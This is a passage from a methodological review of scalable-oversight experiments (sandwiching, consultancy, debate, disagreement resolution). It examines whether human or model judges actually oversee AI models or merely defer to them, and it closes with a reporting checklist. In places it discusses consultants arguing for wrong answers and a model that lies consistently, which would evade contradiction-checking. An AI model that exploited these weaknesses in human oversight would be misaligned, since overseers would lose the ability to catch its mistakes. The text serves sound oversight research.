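Correcting for guessing and overconfidence doesn't show whether participants oversaw the model or just believed it. Someone who would score 55% alone can reach 75% by copying a model that is right 75% of the time. This 20-point gain involves no oversight, and it would disappear if the model became less trustworthy.

### Comparisons a gain should survive

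As well as the unassisted baseline, the assisted score should beat the model's own score on the same questions with reasonably good prompts.

The assisted participants' score should also beat that of someone who always accepts the answer the model gives during the session. That baseline can differ from the model's own score, because a model may change its answer in a long chat. In ordinary consultancy, always deferring scores only 50%, however good the model is, so the baseline is much easier to beat.

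The know-or-defer strategy sets a higher bar. People answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. This takes no skill at judging the model, but it can beat both the person and the model because they know different things. If people know a share c of the answers and the model has accuracy m, the expected score is

c + (1 − c)m

The formula assumes that people recognize which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't.

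On MMLU, Bowman and colleagues' non-experts scored 57.2% alone, which corresponds to a known share of 42.9%. If they had deferred on the other 57.1% of questions to a model that was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored 75.6%. The table gives the predictions for both question sets (own arithmetic).

| Strategy or condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
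| Always defer, model asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Always defer, best-prompted model | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Know or defer, model asked plainly | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Know or defer, best-prompted model | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Non-experts with the model (observed) | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On MMLU, participants scored almost exactly what they would have if they had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the plainly asked model on the rest. On QuALITY, they scored 4.8 points above that prediction, but slightly below the one based on the best-prompted model. The fairest prediction is probably somewhere between the two, because participants could ask the model to reason step by step but couldn't generate twenty chains of reasoning and have another model pick the best.

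These comparisons are imprecise because each condition used only 100 questions and all four people answered the same ones. The difference between the observed and predicted scores has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, depending on how closely people's answers to the same question agree.

The independence assumption probably makes the predictions too high, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. If the model was right on 70% of the MMLU questions that people knew, it must have been right on about 48% of the others to average 57.2%. Know-or-defer would then score only 70%, five points below the participants.

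Partial knowledge makes less difference than we might expect. The formula can also be written as

predicted error rate = k/(k − 1) × people's error rate × model's error rate

This prediction stays the same if people can rule out some distractors on the questions they don't know, reject the model's answer when it is one of those, and guess among the remaining options. But this is true only if the model's mistakes are spread evenly across the distractors. If people could rule out one distractor on each MMLU question they didn't know, but the model never chose that distractor, the prediction would fall from 75.6% to 72.5%.

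A researcher can avoid most of these assumptions by asking participants for an answer and a confidence rating before they see the model's answer. The researcher can then calculate the know-or-defer score by keeping each confident answer and replacing the others with the model's. The researcher should use practice questions to set the cut-off for "confident", because keeping an answer helps only if people at that level of confidence are right more often than the model.

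### What Bowman and colleagues' transcripts show

Recchia and colleagues looked for this strategy in Bowman and colleagues' transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly (p = 0.013). They were most accurate when they sent none, and less accurate when they had reset the conversation at least once. Bowman and colleagues' replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

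Recchia and colleagues conclude that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The high accuracy without any messages is good evidence for the first part. The second part is less certain, because someone who carefully cross-examined the model would also need more messages on hard questions and get more of them wrong. The MMLU conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets, which is a lot of effort if people were simply accepting the model's answers. The p-values are also probably too small, since the 399 conversations came from four people answering the same 100 questions.

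On QuALITY, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that know-or-defer would have been little use there, because nobody had time to read the whole story. Participants could also check the model's claims, and several asked it for quotations or searched the story for terms it mentioned. Such checking is closer to real oversight and could explain why participants beat the plain know-or-defer prediction, but it requires a text to check against.

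### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A single accuracy figure hides whether people caught the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a judge rejects half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. After rejecting an answer, the judge guesses among the other options. With two options, the judge scores

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%

With four options, rejecting a wrong answer still leaves three to choose from, so the score is

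0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 72%

The same judge scores five points higher than always deferring when there are two options, but three points lower when there are four (own arithmetic). With this model, a judge choosing between two options has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones to do better than always deferring. With four options, a judge who rejects an answer and then guesses at random among the other three has to reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones.

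A study can avoid this problem by asking people to accept or reject the model's answer before they choose a replacement. The judge in the example makes the correct decision 80% of the time in either format. Researchers should report how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones, since the two mistakes may have very different consequences.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as separate errors in a mathematical model of a person checking a claim. The person accepts the claim only if it passes enough checks, such as comparing randomly chosen entries in a schedule. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but gives them another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

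Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time and wrongly fails a true one 5% of the time, with independent results. Using five checks instead of one cuts the share of false claims let through from 50% to 3%, but raises the share of true claims rejected from 5% to 23%. If 75% of claims are true, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 82% (own arithmetic). For a medical or security decision, the five checks would probably still be better. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested their ideas only in simulations between language models, so they don't estimate how reliably people carry out the checks.

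### Chatting with a model that is usually right

In a study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the chat, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

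| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% |
| After the chat, without the arguments | 69% |
| After the chat, with the arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The people who didn't see the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003). For those who saw them, the difference from the model wasn't significant (p = 0.37), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much their accuracy rose. A study that compared them only with the unassisted baseline would have found gains of about 14 and 18 points, and both methods could have seemed successful.

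Know-or-defer would have scored 77.5% if participants had recognized the 10% of answers that they knew under the knows-or-guesses model. But even when they said they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time, so keeping those answers instead of the AI's would have lowered their scores.

The longer version of the paper reports 72 cases in which people were right when the model's direct answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced one such question, so they got 37.5% of them right. To reach their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have got about 82% right when the model was right. They therefore went against its wrong answers only about twice as often as its right ones, and they needed to do so three times as often to beat it (own arithmetic).

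Only some of those 72 successes came from good judgment. In 20 cases, the model supported the right answer during the chat. Twelve more involved accidental answers, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information from the chat. In the remaining 40, participants drew out contradictions or combined what they had learned from different questions. Those 40 are about a fifth of the cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong.

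Participants who saw both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), and they moved less towards its answer. This is encouraging, but the accuracy comparison was exploratory. They also had worse Brier scores (p = 0.006), apparently because the other group trusted the model more and it was usually right. A method can therefore make people better at catching mistakes and still give worse results on an overall measure of confidence.

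Recchia and colleagues note that participants spent a median of seven minutes per question, had no outside sources and may not all have tried hard. They also warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a model that lies consistently. The paper attributes the 75% figure to GPT-4 in one place and to GPT-3.5 in others. If it came from GPT-4, participants who always deferred to GPT-3.5 in the chat might have scored less than 75%.

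### Twenty minutes of research

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions each over several weeks, on similar subjects. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final probability.

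The intervention group also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The main outcomes were accuracy and the log-odds people gave to the right answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 0 means a probability of 50% and 1.15 means 76%.

| Outcome | With research questions | Without them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
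| Final log-odds on the right answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Rise in log-odds from the start | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

None of the differences was significant, and all three went against the intervention. We calculate that the margin of error on the accuracy difference is about two points for these particular questions, so the study gives fairly strong evidence against a large benefit. A secondary analysis found that log-odds rose significantly less in the intervention group (p = 0.010), but its statistical model did not account for differences in how much individuals gained, so that p-value may be too small.

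The result also varied between two waves of participants. The research questions made all three outcomes significantly worse in the first wave, which had 67 people, but made no clear difference in the second, which had 39. The second wave had new instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer, but it was also smaller, so we can't tell whether the incentives helped.

Both groups started with average log-odds of about 0.15 on the right answer, or 54%, and finished close to the model's accuracy. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but their confidence in its wrong answers still rose after they did their own research, even in the wave with bonuses. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one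 already believes.

The research questions may have been part of the problem. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed those written for the model's twelve wrong answers and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Following the rest would have taken time without exposing the mistake.

Ten more people answered the questions using web search but no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had GPT-4's answers, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Recchia and colleagues didn't assign this group at random, and an average from ten people is imprecise, but the result shows how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. GPT-4 and research together added about 20 points over people's first guesses, but GPT-4 added almost nothing over research alone.

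Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods and two-option questions. They didn't test debates with several turns, and judges with more expertise might be less easily misled.

### When the model chooses its own side

Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline because deferring to a model is a strong strategy when the model is usually reliable. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose itself and the other defends the opposite answer. For this comparison, they reused their existing consultancies and debates and tracked which side matched the model's own answer.

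In open consultancy, the judges, which were also language models, tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate than in consultancy when the first debater had chosen the right answer, but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one.

This didn't make debate more accurate overall. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

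This trade-off becomes harder as the model improves. If the model is right 84% of the time, as it was on text-only tasks without a hidden text, each point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancels out 5.3 points gained on its wrong ones. If researchers assign the right answer half the time, losses and gains count equally. This is how debate can easily beat ordinary consultancy and still lose to open consultancy with the same judges.

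Directly comparing how judges do when the model is right and when it is wrong can also mislead. A model tends to choose the wrong answer on harder questions, so judges might do badly on those even without its advice. Researchers should report the unassisted baseline separately for each group of questions.

Debate has beaten open consultancy in some experiments with model judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, while open consultancy had no critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

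Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 as their main measure because it gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. With accuracy, a judge that approves everything scores well when most solutions are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of solutions deserving the verdict that receive it.

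If 75% of solutions are right, approving every solution gives 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 43%. Rejecting half of the wrong solutions and a tenth of the right ones raises accuracy to 80% and macro-F1 to 71% (own arithmetic).

Debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points on three of five model pairs and made no significant difference on the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain on one of those three pairs was 7 points. On the three that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique, without further rounds of argument, produced almost all of the benefit.

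The gains appeared when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but researchers can measure both conditions before they run a study with people.

### When one of two consultants must be right

An oversight method can also look good because of the questions researchers choose. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called disagreement resolution, in which two strong models discussed difficult exam questions and changed their answers if the other persuaded them. A weaker model then gave the final answer. The paper compared this method with debate, in which neither strong model could change sides.

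The study used only questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was initially right, so a judge could score 50% by picking one of their first answers at random, however many options the original question had. The table gives averages over three question sets, two pairs of consultants and two judges. I calculated the coin-flip row myself.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
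| Debate | 49.2% |
| Coin flip between the two consultants | 50.0% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trust the stronger consultant | 64.6% |

Debate raises the judge's unassisted score by almost 30 points, but a coin flip would raise it slightly more. Disagreement resolution scores 13 points higher than debate, but still lower than trusting the stronger consultant. That requires knowing which consultant is stronger, though the same one in each pair was stronger on all three sets.

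Most of the improvement seems to come from the consultants. When they agreed, one of the judges accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends little on the judge and can fail when the consultants agree on a wrong answer. With one pair of consultants, the method scored 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for the stronger consultant alone, so the discussion sometimes produced better answers than either consultant would have given alone. The method may be a good way to get answers from models, but these results are weak evidence that the judge can oversee them.

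### Has any method beaten open consultancy with human judges?

Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues), doesn't change that. Its five experiments included 507 people in total and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and consultant.

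In each question, people chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They answered before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected mistakes or introduced them.

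Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with ordinary consultancy. The researchers assigned the consultant's answer, so this result doesn't show that debate would beat a model giving its own best answer.

The improvement is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people in the debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy experiment. With 92 people, a score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly above chance. The nine-point difference between debate and consultancy at the end has a margin of error of about 15 points (own arithmetic). Some of the rise could also come from people who guessed wrongly at the start and guessed again. If those people instead held false beliefs, moving them up to 50% would still be progress.

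A person who adopted the answer of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have scored far above 57.6%. Before reading any debate, each model chose the true statement about 85% of the time when the researchers hadn't given it a prior belief. Carro and colleagues treat both models as weaker than the debaters.

Elasky and colleagues showed that a method can beat open consultancy, but their judges were all models. A direct test with people would randomly assign them to open consultancy or another method, using the same model and questions for both. The model would need to give enough wrong answers to measure how often people catch them. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 independent judgments of wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, this requires about 960 judgments in each condition, or 384 if it is right 75% of the time (own arithmetic).

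Researchers could include more questions that the model gets wrong and then reweight the results to match its normal accuracy. But participants might notice that the model is wrong unusually often and become more suspicious than they would be in practice.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a sandwiching study should include:

- **Format:** the number of options, how the researchers chose the distractors, the chance floor, and both plain and corrected scores.
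- **Participants:** who they were, which ones the researchers excluded and why, and the main result with everyone included.
- **Baseline and ceiling:** scores from the same questions and format as the assisted score, from people who had no part in selecting the questions. The baseline should allow the same time and outside sources, such as web search.
- **Deference:** the score of the model alone, the score from always accepting its answer during the session, and the know-or-defer score.
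- **Model's mistakes:** accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong, with the number of judgments in each group, how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones.
- **Confidence:** a proper score and calibration, with any limits on the allowed probabilities.
- **Incentives and blanks:** how the researchers paid participants, and how they scored unanswered questions.
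- **Uncertainty:** a margin of error for the gain that allows for several answers from the same person and to the same question.
- **Plan:** which comparisons the researchers chose before collecting data, and which they added afterwards.
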